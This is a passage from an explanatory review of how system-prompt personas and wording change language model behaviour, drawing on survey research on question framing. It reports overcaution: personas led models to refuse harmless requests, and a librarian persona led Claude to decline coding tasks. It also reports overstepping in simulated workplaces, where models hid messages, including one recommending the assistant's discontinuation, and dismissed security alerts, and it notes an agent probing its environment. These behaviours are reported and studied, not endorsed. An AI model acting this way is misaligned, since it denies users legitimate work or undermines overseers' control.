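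An operator therefore has to consider the effect of warmth separately from the effect of adding a persona. Making a persona warmer may well raise sycophancy compared with a cooler persona, while adding any persona to a plain assistant could raise or lower it.

### Beliefs about the world

A short identity can also change what a model says it believes. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave eight models two psychological questionnaires under one-sentence system prompts, repeating each questionnaire ten times. One covered basic beliefs, such as whether the world is good or safe. The other had 42 questions on topics such as morality, authority and nature, with 119 possible positions.

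The models' basic beliefs hardly changed, but their broader worldview answers shifted more, and in ways the prompts did not mention. "You are a philosopher" moved models towards the view that reality is spiritual. "You are a tax accountant" moved them towards hierarchical authority and towards putting human interests above the rest of nature. "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes" changed the most positions.

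The tax-evasion sentence also made models refuse more harmful requests, along with many more harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" A test that used only harmful requests would make this look like a safety improvement. Adopting a crooked accountant's values should have made the models more willing to help, so they may have taken the sentence as a warning about the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not complete the questionnaire on basic beliefs under that prompt.

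Describing an outlook instead of a job had a wide effect too. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care for all beings changed more than half of the worldview positions. It increased safe responses to harmful requests with few extra refusals of harmless ones. The prompt was far longer than the identity sentences, so its length may explain part of the difference.

Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how a model behaves. A model can pick the answer an accountant would give and still respond to a question about wildlife exactly as it did before. The results on refusals are more informative because they record what the models did, but the comparison on harmless requests covered only four models.

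### Goals and initiative

The stakes are higher when a model can send emails or hide messages. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied what leads models to act in ways the people in charge would disapprove of. They tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant chose which Slack messages to show a chief executive, and could hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant.

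The researchers varied 12 features of each workplace independently and at random, including several instructions in the system prompt. Over more than 600,000 runs, they estimated how much each feature multiplied the odds of an unsanctioned action. Doubling the odds raises a 5% rate to about 10% and a 33% rate to 50%.

Four features had the largest effects:

- an instruction to pursue a goal, such as supporting decisions that maximise business value;
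- a conflict between that goal and what people in the company wanted;
- an instruction against doing things that people would not want, which reduced unsanctioned actions;
- an instruction to act independently or to consult people.

The strongest version of the independence instruction began "Be agentic and solve problems on your own." It did not mention hiding messages or dismissing security alerts, so any increase in these was spillover. These behaviours were still fairly closely related to the instruction, because a model told to act without help has some reason to think it need not ask permission. The goal instructions, which described what the company valued, are a clearer case of spillover. When they had a marked effect, they increased unsanctioned actions about nine times in ten.

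The models wrote their reasoning between tags, and renaming the tags had very little effect on the models' behaviour.

The team had to keep rewriting the workplaces before models misbehaved often enough to study, so their results show which instructions matter in situations where misbehaviour is already likely. They are weak evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would misbehave. Gemini 2.5 Pro took unsanctioned actions in all 11 workplaces, while GPT-5 did so in only one. An instruction that doubles the odds has no visible effect on a model that almost never misbehaves, just as the invented contrarian stayed rare when his starting probability was low.

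### Accuracy and willingness to do the work

Guides to prompting often recommend opening with a line such as "You are a world-class expert in physics". If a model takes on a character's traits, it might take on the expert's knowledge too. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested this on six models from 2024 and 2025. The test used 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, each asked 25 times under every prompt.

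On the science questions, no expert persona reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the other set, the researchers found nine statistically significant declines, and only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reliably improved. All five expert personas raised its accuracy, the engineering expert by about 9 percentage points. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain.

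This null result is solid because each prompt produced 4,950 answers per model on the science questions alone, so the researchers would probably have noticed a large and general benefit. But every run also kept a system prompt that called the model "a very intelligent assistant", which may have left less for an expert persona to add. The expert line apparently came after that prompt, so the test doesn't quite match the case of an operator who uses the expert line as the whole system prompt.

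Personas that implied ignorance had clearer effects. o4-mini answered the science questions less accurately when given the persona of a layperson, a young child or a toddler. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points when it was given the persona of a young child who "sometimes mixes things up". Nobody has explained this gain, but the researchers compared so many combinations of prompt and model that we should expect a few odd results.

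Giving a model an expert persona from an unrelated field could also stop it from answering. With such a persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined a typical question in more than 10 of 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, saw the same thing happen with programming. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve coding tasks, five times each, under four system prompts. One had no persona, two described software engineers, and one was a several-paragraph description of a research librarian called Linnea that didn't mention programming or tell the model to refuse anything.

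With the librarian prompt, Claude's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.67, where 1 means the code passed every test. In 55 of 60 replies, Claude added a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and 12 replies contained no code. If those 12 scored zero, the other 48 averaged about 0.84, so the missing code accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 added no disclaimers, never declined a task and scored 0.95, compared with 0.97 without a persona.

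The researchers included Linnea only as a comparison for the engineers and counted the disclaimers after noticing them, but the difference between the models is too large to be chance. It also conflicts with the PersonaScope results, in which a Claude model was the one that resisted personas. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are different models, and a librarian is a much milder character than Voldemort, so a model's resistance to playing villains may not extend to ordinary people.

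One of the engineers, Ron, was a minimalist whose description mentioned that his code tends to run short. With this description, Claude's replies shrank by 30% and GPT-5.5's by 25%. GPT-5.5 therefore did respond to its system prompt. It followed a hint about style, but it kept programming when given a librarian's life story.

Neither engineer persona improved the scores. Salomon and colleagues point out that the scores were already close to the maximum without a persona, so their tasks could not have shown much improvement. The Wharton tests used hard questions, so they are better evidence of whether a persona can improve scores.

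### Where the spread is wide

An order to stay in character, a goal to pursue or a description of an outlook can affect many decisions, because each applies to whatever the user asks next. A job title alone usually does less. It changes the model's manner and some of its stated opinions, but seldom makes it more accurate. A title can have a larger effect when it gives the model a reason not to do the task, as with the librarian and the tax evader. An operator can check for this before testing by asking whether the person in the prompt would normally do the work that users will request.

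Voice, length and stated opinions shift readily, while refusals of serious harm are harder to change. Of the 48 system prompts that Hunter and colleagues tried, 46 changed their target trait. The two failures came from the prompt that told a model to help harm, sabotage or retaliate against people, which had little effect on either model. If a direct order barely changes a behaviour, an unrelated instruction probably won't change it much either. This inference isn't fully reliable, though, because the Voldemort character changed GPT-4.1's answers to harmful requests a good deal.

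The studies disagree most about whether results carry over from one model to another. Hunter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between two models' side effects, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.006 between their personas' effects on Claude and Nova across five kinds of task. The near-zero figure is weaker evidence than it looks because each result behind it rests on only 20 questions, Claude hardly changed on some tasks, and both models already had perfect scores on the reasoning problems. With so little real change to compare, random variation would hide most of any agreement between the models.

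Even so, a high correlation between two models means that their side effects come in a similar order, not that they are similar in size. Refusals could have been the most likely side effect of the librarian persona on both Claude and GPT-5.5, and an operator who tested only GPT-5.5 would still have missed the problem. Results from another model can help an operator choose what to test, but they are a poor reason to skip testing.

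Most of these experiments compared a short prompt with no prompt, or one complete persona with another. The edits behind the trouble with Grok and Claude Code instead added a few lines to prompts that were already long. The workplace experiments of Järviniemi and colleagues come closest to this, since they changed single instructions within a detailed prompt. Instructions about goals and independence still had some of the largest effects there, so a long prompt does not necessarily protect a model's behaviour from one added sentence.

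## How much the choice of words matters when the meaning stays the same

Two sentences with the same meaning may affect a model differently. If so, an operator who tests "Be friendly" can't assume the result will hold for "Use a friendly tone".

### Edits that keep the meaning and edits that only seem to

A format edit changes a prompt's layout but not its words, such as turning a paragraph into bullet points, adding a blank line or replacing a colon with a dash. A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the request, as when "Keep answers brief" becomes "Give short answers". A paraphrase set is a group of different wordings of one instruction.

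Some edits look like paraphrases but change the request. "Be concise" lets the model judge how long each answer should be, so a hard question may still get 300 words, while "Use at most 100 words" sets the same limit for every question. If an operator swaps one for the other and the answers change, the model has followed its instructions. Only format edits and true paraphrases can test sensitivity to wording, because they keep the meaning the same.

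In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners' writing, Kishore (2026) calls a rewording that adds a criterion "a different instrument, not a different prompt". Kishore recommends having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before data collection. But wordings that are almost identical make a model look steadier than it is.

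The line between format and meaning is not always clear. Writing "NEVER" instead of "never" changes only the format, but capitals in a system prompt usually mark a rule as important, so a model has some reason to treat the two differently.

### Formatting, accuracy and crude scoring

Much of the concern about wording goes back to a 2023 paper by Sclar, Choi and colleagues, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied only the layout of prompts for 53 classification tasks, changing features such as separators, spacing, capitals in labels and the numbering of options. With ten random layouts per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B.

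Changing the layout could also reverse which model scored higher. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points, a different layout reversed the result by at least as much 14% of the time. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another.

These studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, which only had to pick a label. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity reported in such studies comes from crude scoring. Common methods search the reply for an exact answer or check which option the model gives the highest probability. If the prompt's layout leads a model to write out the right answer in words when the scoring program accepts only a letter, the program marks it wrong.

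Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six tests, using 12 versions of the prompt. Where they could, they scored the answers both with the older methods and with a judge model that had the correct answer. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% under the older methods, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point with the judge model, and the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The two approaches gave similar results on a mathematics test, where the scoring program already recognised equivalent forms of an answer. Sensitivity was low wherever the scoring was good, which supports the objection well.

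However, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each of the six tests under all 12 prompts. Overall, 73% of questions got the same verdict under every prompt. On a set of very hard science questions only 52% did, so the wording changed whether Gemma-2 was right on nearly half of them, though the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Chance explains little of this, since the models always chose the most probable next word. An operator worried about rare but serious mistakes therefore can't rely on a steady average.

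Newer models are still somewhat sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in standard tests without changing the right answers. Paraphrasing usually did little harm. They tried three styles of paraphrase on six multiple-choice tests, and on average the worst style lowered scores by about 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, at most 1.2 for the six open models, and 5.7 for GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning. Typos, spacing errors and similar damage lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions tidier, so rewordings by people could do more harm.

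Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but that figure covers typos and stray quotation marks as well as paraphrases. They also attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to these alterations. They ran each test once, so this share includes random variation and is an upper limit.

The scoring objection is strongest for tests with known answers. A reply has no correct level of warmth, so a judge model can't settle questions about character the same way.

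### Rewording what the user says

Researchers studying behaviour have mostly reworded the user's message, not the system prompt. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions about images, such as clock faces and pathology slides, along with a message in which the user asserted a wrong answer. They compared five kinds of pressure, with four versions of each. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

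| Kind of pressure | Original wording | Rate | Rates for three paraphrases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The answer is…" | 62.5% | 47.3%, 68.3%, 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Authority | "As an expert in this field, I can confirm…" | 47.9% | 52.1%, 47.9%, 36.4% | 46.1% |
| Consensus | "Everyone I have consulted agrees…" | 43.1% | 25.5%, 35.9%, 32.5% | 34.2% |
| Conviction | "I am absolutely convinced…" | 26.1% | 33.9%, 35.6%, 35.3% | 32.7% |
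| Belief | "I believe the correct answer is…" | 32.5% | 25.0%, 24.6%, 29.2% | 27.8% |

The kind of pressure mattered more than the wording. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times that between wordings of the same kind. Wording still made a visible difference. Changing "The answer is" to "It's" cut the rate by 15 points.

The wording also changed one of the study's conclusions. In the main experiment, which used only the original wordings, the belief message produced a statistically significant increase in sycophancy over the conviction message. But all three paraphrases of the conviction message produced higher rates than any version of the belief message. With all four wordings included, Islam and colleagues could no longer tell which kind of pressure was stronger.

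Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) also varied the user's messages in *SyPS* (Sycophancy Prompt Sensitivity). They gave nine open models eight versions of each message, including some where the user sounded confident, unsure or upset, or asked for reassurance. Models agreed with unsupported statements 22 percentage points more often when users asked for reassurance. Asking for an independent judgment lowered agreement by 20 points.

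The sensitivity score is the share of version pairs for which a model gives different verdicts. Eight versions make 28 pairs, so if only one version flips the verdict, 7 pairs differ and the score is 0.25. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.23 on the unsupported statements, or roughly one flip per item. A low score isn't necessarily good, because a model that flatters the user every time scores zero.

A high score doesn't show sensitivity to wording either, because a user who asks for reassurance has said something different from one who doesn't. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence with a small check, in which they wrote two paraphrases for each of three cues and tested them on two sets of messages. The average effect kept its direction in five of six comparisons, and the effect of asking for reassurance on agreement with unsupported statements was 20 points instead of 22. In the sixth comparison,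 the effect of an upset user went from −0.8 to +1.4 points, both close to zero. Averaging the two paraphrases could hide a difference between them.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found even less sensitivity to wording. Its researchers reworded 262 questions about which of several problems to deal with first and found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices. They had screened the paraphrases for equivalent meaning, which probably helped keep the choices stable.

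### Personality questionnaires

The largest study of stability, PERSIST, found more variation. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models answered personality questionnaires written for people, and versions adapted for language models. The researchers shuffled the questions into 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question.

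Reordering the questions was enough to change the answers. The models answered one question at a time with the earlier ones still in the conversation, so a new order also changed the text before each question. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A model that answered 4 in nine runs and 5 in a tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3, so this figure alone doesn't imply large changes in the answers.

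In the four largest models in this comparison, paraphrasing added variation beyond what reordering caused, but it did not do so reliably in the 19 smaller ones. Four models are too few to establish that larger models are more sensitive to wording.

A detailed persona did not reliably make models' answers more consistent. Answers varied less when models played a Buddhist monk than when they responded as the default assistant, and more when the persona had symptoms of schizophrenia. Asking models to reason before answering also usually increased the variation.

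Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. Their data don't establish this, because questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how a model behaves. They also reworded the questions, not the instructions, so their results are more relevant to the reliability of questionnaires than to prompt edits. Survey researchers have long known that people's answers also depend on the order and wording of questions.

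### Neutral prompts that take a side

Researchers sometimes believe they have kept the meaning constant when they haven't. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compares two ways of writing user messages to measure a model's political stance. One set used templates with a slot for the topic, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" A language model wrote the other set, using real user messages as examples. Both sets included messages that were meant to be neutral.

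Three judge models placed each reply from GPT 5.4 mini on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral. When the message was a neutral request for information about climate change, replies averaged −1.63 with the templates, a strong lean towards urgent action, and −0.39 with the other set. Across six topics and three kinds of request, the two methods differed by an average of 0.42 points on neutral messages.

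Chalkidis traces much of the gap to the text in the slot. The model seems to have treated "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" as implying that the problem is severe, and "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" as implying that the invasion was unjustified. These two topics account for 85% of the total difference on neutral messages. The average gap on the other four topics was only about 0.1.

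Crude scoring can't easily explain this result, since the judges read whole replies and mostly agreed with one another. But the two sets asked somewhat different questions, so wording may not be the only cause. A study using only the templates would have attributed the lean entirely to the model, when part of it came from the messages. An operator could make the same mistake by testing an assistant's even-handedness with questions that already favour one side.

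### Rewording the system prompt itself

Few of these experiments reworded a system prompt, and those that did mostly measured narrow tasks. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to label work tasks by how exposed they are to automation. It tested three paraphrases of the system prompt on 1,000 tasks each, keeping every threshold and rule. The new labels matched the original ones on whether a task was exposed at all in 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of cases. Some of the mismatches may be due to chance. The effect was also small on the finer scale, where at least 96% of tasks stayed within one level of their original label.

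In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), five paraphrased system prompts changed a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems only modestly.

Some behaviours are much more sensitive to wording than others, even within one experiment. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested two models as agents that decide for themselves what to do, and reworded their instructions twice. The main behaviours, such as exploring and producing files, appeared under every wording. But one model, which had probed the boundaries of its environment 2.7 to 3.7 times per run, did so only 0.0 to 0.1 times per run under the new wordings. An operator who checked only whether the agent still did its work would have missed the change.

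None of these tests measured the effect of rewording one line of a long chat prompt on warmth, honesty and other traits, so the evidence on paraphrases doesn't settle how much a deployed assistant's character depends on exact wording.

### Where the variation comes from

An operator comparing two instructions needs to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of its wording. In its simplest form, the breakdown is:

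total variance = between instructions + between paraphrases + between test questions + between repeated samples

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The four parts are:

- **Between instructions:** the difference the operator wants to measure.
- **Between paraphrases:** the spread among different wordings of the same instruction.
- **Between test questions:** the spread that arises because some questions invite flattery, for example, more than others do.
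- **Between repeated samples:** the chance variation when a model answers the same question under the same prompt several times.

A fuller version adds interactions, such as a wording that matters only for certain questions.

In the study by Islam and colleagues, which varied the kind of pressure instead of the instructions, the test questions account for about 62% of the variance, differences between models for 25%, the kind of pressure for 11% and the paraphrases for 2%. These shares come from squaring the study's standard deviations and leave out chance variation.

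Wording accounted for only two per cent of the variation, but that was enough to change the ranking of belief and conviction. Questions and models caused much more variation, but they were largely the same for all five kinds of pressure, so their effects mostly cancelled out in the comparison. The effect of wording remained because each kind of pressure was worded differently.

Suppose an operator tests *v* wordings of an instruction on *n* questions, with *r* replies to each. Ignoring interactions, the variance of the error in the instruction's average score is:

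paraphrase variance ÷ *v* + question variance ÷ *n* + sample variance ÷ (*v* × *n* × *r*)

Adding more questions shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged. Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) show that ordinary confidence intervals, which ignore the choice of wording and judge model, contain the true value less often as the number of questions grows. The interval gets narrower but stays centred on the result for one particular wording.

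Repeating the same prompt is also a poor substitute for testing more wordings. In Kishore's simulated grading data, repeated runs of one prompt on one model agreed closely, at 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single grade was only 0.74 once other acceptable wordings and models counted as sources of error. Five runs of the same prompt raised this to 0.78, while one run of each of four wordings raised it to 0.84. Kishore chose the variances in advance, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic but don't measure any real model.

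The overall effect of rewording can also be tiny. Messing analysed safety ratings by three judge models and found that the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance on its own, while the choice of judge accounted for 43.8%. But another 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently.

### A false ranking from one wording each

In an invented example, a bank is deciding whether to tell its assistant to be friendly or professional, and wants whichever instruction leads to less flattery. Each instruction has four wordings, and the table gives the true share of replies that flatter the customer.

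| Wording | Friendly | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 24% |
| Second | 27% | 19% |
| Third | 30% | 17% |
| Fourth | 25% | 20% |
| Average | 25% | 20% |

The bank tests only the first wording of each instruction, on 2,000 conversations. It finds that the friendly assistant flatters customers about 6 percentage points less often, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and concludes that friendliness reduces flattery. Averaged over all four wordings, however, the friendly assistant flatters them 5 points more often. Testing 20,000 conversations would cut the margin of error to about 0.8 points and make the bank more confident in the wrong conclusion.

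The bank was somewhat unlucky, because the friendly wording comes out ahead in only three of the 16 ways to pair a friendly wording with a professional one. Using all four wordings of each instruction reverses the ranking, but the 5-point gap is still uncertain. Scores for different wordings of the same instruction have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so if the bank wants a conclusion that also covers wordings it hasn't tried, the comparison has a standard error of about 3 points. The bank can reduce that error only by testing more wordings.

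How much this matters depends on what the bank does next. If it releases the first friendly wording with the same model and prompt it tested, 18% is the right figure and the other wordings are irrelevant. But if a colleague later tidies up the sentence and ends up with the third wording, the rate rises to 30%, although nobody meant to change the instruction.

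## What survey research on question wording offers prompt writers

Survey researchers have faced a problem similar to that of prompt writers since at least 1941. They ask thousands of people the same question and need to know whether a different wording with the same meaning would have produced different answers. Their experiments suggest which kinds of rewording might matter in a prompt, and they have developed several ways to test a question before using it.

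### "Forbid" and "allow"

In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of a sample of Americans whether their country should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and asked the rest whether it should "forbid" them. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% said no to allowing the speeches, but only 46% said yes to forbidding them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* gives 75% and 54%, probably because its figures leave out people with no opinion.

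This design is called a split-ballot experiment. Each respondent hears a randomly chosen version, so the two groups should hold much the same opinions, and any gap in their answers too big to be luck must come from the wording.

Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people, and found a statistically significant gap in the same direction in 35 of them. The effect was 1.96 standard deviations, about three times Rugg's 0.65.

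Other topics give less consistent results. Frankovic reports that 13% of New Zealanders in 1989 agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. But in an American survey that year, 34% would forbid a speech by an "admitted communist" and 35% would not allow it. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) summarises a 1999 meta-analysis in which the average effect was large, but effects varied so much between experiments that some would show the opposite. A wording effect can therefore be very reliable for one question and absent from a similar one.

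Kamoen and colleagues found the same unevenness with other opposites. In twelve experiments, Dutch readers rated a text using 13 pairs of words, such as "personal" and "impersonal". For five pairs, readers generally judged the text more favourably when the question used the negative word. For example, they rated a text 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. The other eight pairs showed no general effect.

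Researchers have explained the gap between "forbid" and "allow" in several ways. *Not forbidding isn’t allowing* presents evidence from 1,008 German adults that people with no strong view say no to both questions. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* argues that people hold the same attitude under either wording but translate it differently into the available answers. Frankovic mentions a simpler possibility, that "forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" can suggest approval.

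A model that reads "We forbid jokes" isn't answering a yes-or-no question, so neither indifference nor the meaning of "yes" could produce the effect Rugg found, which leaves only the harsher sound of "forbid". Rugg's result is therefore a reason to test such a line, but a weak basis for predicting its effect.

### Gains and losses

In the best-known wording experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody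 would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

| Description | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

Later studies confirm the effect but find it smaller. Klein and colleagues measured it at 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports an earlier meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems, in which 63% of people chose the certain gain and 41% the certain loss. That 22-point gap is less than half the original gap of 50 points.

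Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life saved or lost adds a little less than the one before. Later work by the same psychologists gives a typical formula for this:

value of saving *x* lives = *x*^0.88

By this formula, saving 200 people for certain is worth 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 93 (a third of 278), so the certain option looks better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the certain loss of 400 counts as 195 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 counts as 186, so the gamble looks less bad. The full theory also gives losses more weight than gains, but that multiplies both figures for deaths equally and doesn't change the choice. This calculation leaves out the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities.

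Other researchers attribute the framing effect to incomplete wording. For example, "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. Kühberger describes an experiment in which the effect disappeared when the certain option stated both numbers. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* also attributes some of the effect to omissions in the descriptions. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reports that the effect can persist with full descriptions, so omission is probably only part of the cause.

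Listeners can also learn something about a speaker from the speaker's choice of words. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects*, point out that people are more likely to mention a research team's success rate if the team impresses them, and its failure rate if it doesn't. Someone who hears "success rate" therefore has a reason to think better of the team, even though either rate can be worked out from the other. If the persona selection model is right, two logically equivalent prompt lines can likewise give a model different evidence about which character to play.

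### Three kinds of framing

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argue that researchers had been using the word "framing" for different things. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Risky-choice framing** describes the same options as gains or losses, and affects how willing people are to take a risk. The disease problem is an example.
- **Attribute framing** describes one feature of something in positive or negative terms, and affects how people rate it. Levin and Gaeth, in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, found that people preferred ground beef labelled "75% lean" to beef labelled "25% fat".
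- **Goal framing** stresses either the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it, and affects how persuasive a message is. A seatbelt campaign could promise safety to people who wear one or warn of injury to people who don't.

The evidence is strongest for risky-choice framing. Kühberger finds less evidence on attribute framing, though most of it is positive. The effects of goal framing in the meta-analyses are very small, and many are indistinguishable from zero.

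Attribute framing can also change what people say more than what they do. Levin and Gaeth found a smaller effect once people had tasted the beef. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of food labels in which the wording had a large effect on attitudes (0.82 standard deviations) and almost none on intentions (0.05). Someone testing a prompt should measure what the assistant does for customers as well as the opinions it states.

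The table adapts these ideas to the invented hardware shop. The lines are illustrations to be tested, and nobody has measured their effects.

| Contrast | One version | Other version | What might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice: gain or loss | "A refund keeps 2 of every 6 unhappy customers. Arguing has a one-in-three chance of keeping all 6, and otherwise keeps none." | "A refund loses 4 of every 6 unhappy customers. Arguing has a one-in-three chance of losing none, and otherwise loses all 6." | How often the assistant argues |
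| Attribute: positive or negative | "Your stock information is right 95% of the time." | "Your stock information is wrong 5% of the time." | How often it tells customers to check |
| Goal: gain or loss | "Customers who get a safety warning have fewer accidents." | "Customers who get no safety warning have more accidents." | How often it gives warnings |
| Permission or prohibition | "You may give discounts of up to 10%." | "Never give a discount of more than 10%." | How often it offers a discount |
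| Trait label or described action | "You are patient." | "If a customer repeats a question, answer it again in full." | Tone, and traits that neither line mentions |

The two wordings in each of the risky choice, attribute and goal pairs are logically equivalent. The two discount lines set the same limit, but "you may" also suggests that giving discounts is part of the job.

The two lines about patience give different instructions. "You are patient" leaves the model to infer what a patient assistant does, and could bring in other traits that usually go with patience. The line describing an action covers only one situation, so it may affect other behavior less, but it won't help when a customer is merely slow to reply. An operator could reasonably compare the two lines to decide which to use, but the result would be little evidence about the effect of wording alone.

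### How survey designers test a question

Survey designers usually combine several methods, because each can miss faults that another would find. Suppose a health survey will ask, "How often do you exercise?"

**Expert review** comes first because it takes few resources. Someone experienced with questionnaires reads the draft and looks for common faults, such as vague terms or two questions in one. A reviewer would probably notice that the question doesn't define exercise or specify a time period. But experts are guessing how other people will read a question, and they can't tell how much a fault will change the results.

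Researchers use cognitive interviews to find out how people interpret a survey question. An interviewer asks perhaps a dozen people to think aloud as they answer, or to repeat the question in their own words. If the question is about exercise, one person may count walking the dog, while another counts only trips to the gym. Both might answer "twice a week", so the survey data wouldn't show the difference. But a dozen people are too few to estimate how common each interpretation is, and thinking aloud may make them more careful than usual. People also can't report an influence they haven't noticed. Rugg's respondents each heard either "forbid" or "allow", so they couldn't know how they would have answered with the other verb.

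Split-ballot experiments measure how much a change in wording affects people's answers. For example, a survey could ask half of its sample about "exercise" and the other half about "exercise, including walking". The experiment can't show which version is better or why the answers differ, and it won't reveal a fault that both versions share.

Wording effects can also fade. CBS News and the New York Times asked Americans whether the Iraq war had been worth the costs, describing the outcome to half of them as "removing Saddam Hussein from power" and to the rest as "the result of the war". Frankovic reports that mentioning Saddam increased support early in the war but made little or no difference later.

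**Pilot runs** test the whole questionnaire on a small sample under realistic conditions. They can show that the interview takes too long, that people skip a question, or that an earlier question affects the answers to a later one. A pilot can easily miss a misreading that produces ordinary-looking answers, as with the dog walker.

All four methods have a counterpart for prompts:

| Survey method | Counterpart for a prompt edit | What it can find | What it can miss |
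|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | A colleague reads the whole prompt with the new line in it | Vague words, and conflicts with other lines | Effects nobody would guess from the text |
| Cognitive interview | The model restates the line and says what it would do in particular cases | Words that allow several readings | A gap between what the model says and what it does |
| Split-ballot experiment | The model answers the same test messages under both versions | The size of a change in behaviour | The reason for the change, and behaviour nobody scored |
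| Pilot run | A small share of real users get the new prompt | Problems with long conversations, tools and unexpected requests | Rare failures, and harm that users don't notice |

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows why one testing method isn't enough, since some expert testers sensed a problem that the user trial had not revealed.

### Do models react to wording as people do?

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested nine language models on several known survey effects, including the "forbid"/"allow" effect. The models generally failed to reproduce the human pattern. They also changed their answers in response to typos, which have little effect on people. The models were from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

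In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose much the same way whether the prompt described gains or losses. Conversational models, which answer directly, were highly sensitive to the description, considerably more so than people. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused this difference.

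This result is reassuring for arithmetic, but it may not apply to character. If a model can calculate that two gambles are worth the same, their wording shouldn't affect its answer, but no calculation shows that "You are patient" and a line about repeated questions should produce the same tone. The study also used only three basic pairs of gambles.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether extra information makes wording matter less. They gave four problems similar to the disease problem to six models that answered without a reasoning step. The problems were about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and each came in a gain version and a loss version. Before choosing, the model could read up to four short cards about matters such as cost or the worst case. The table shows how many percentage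 points more often each model chose the certain option in the gain version than in the loss version.

| Model | No cards | Up to two cards | Up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
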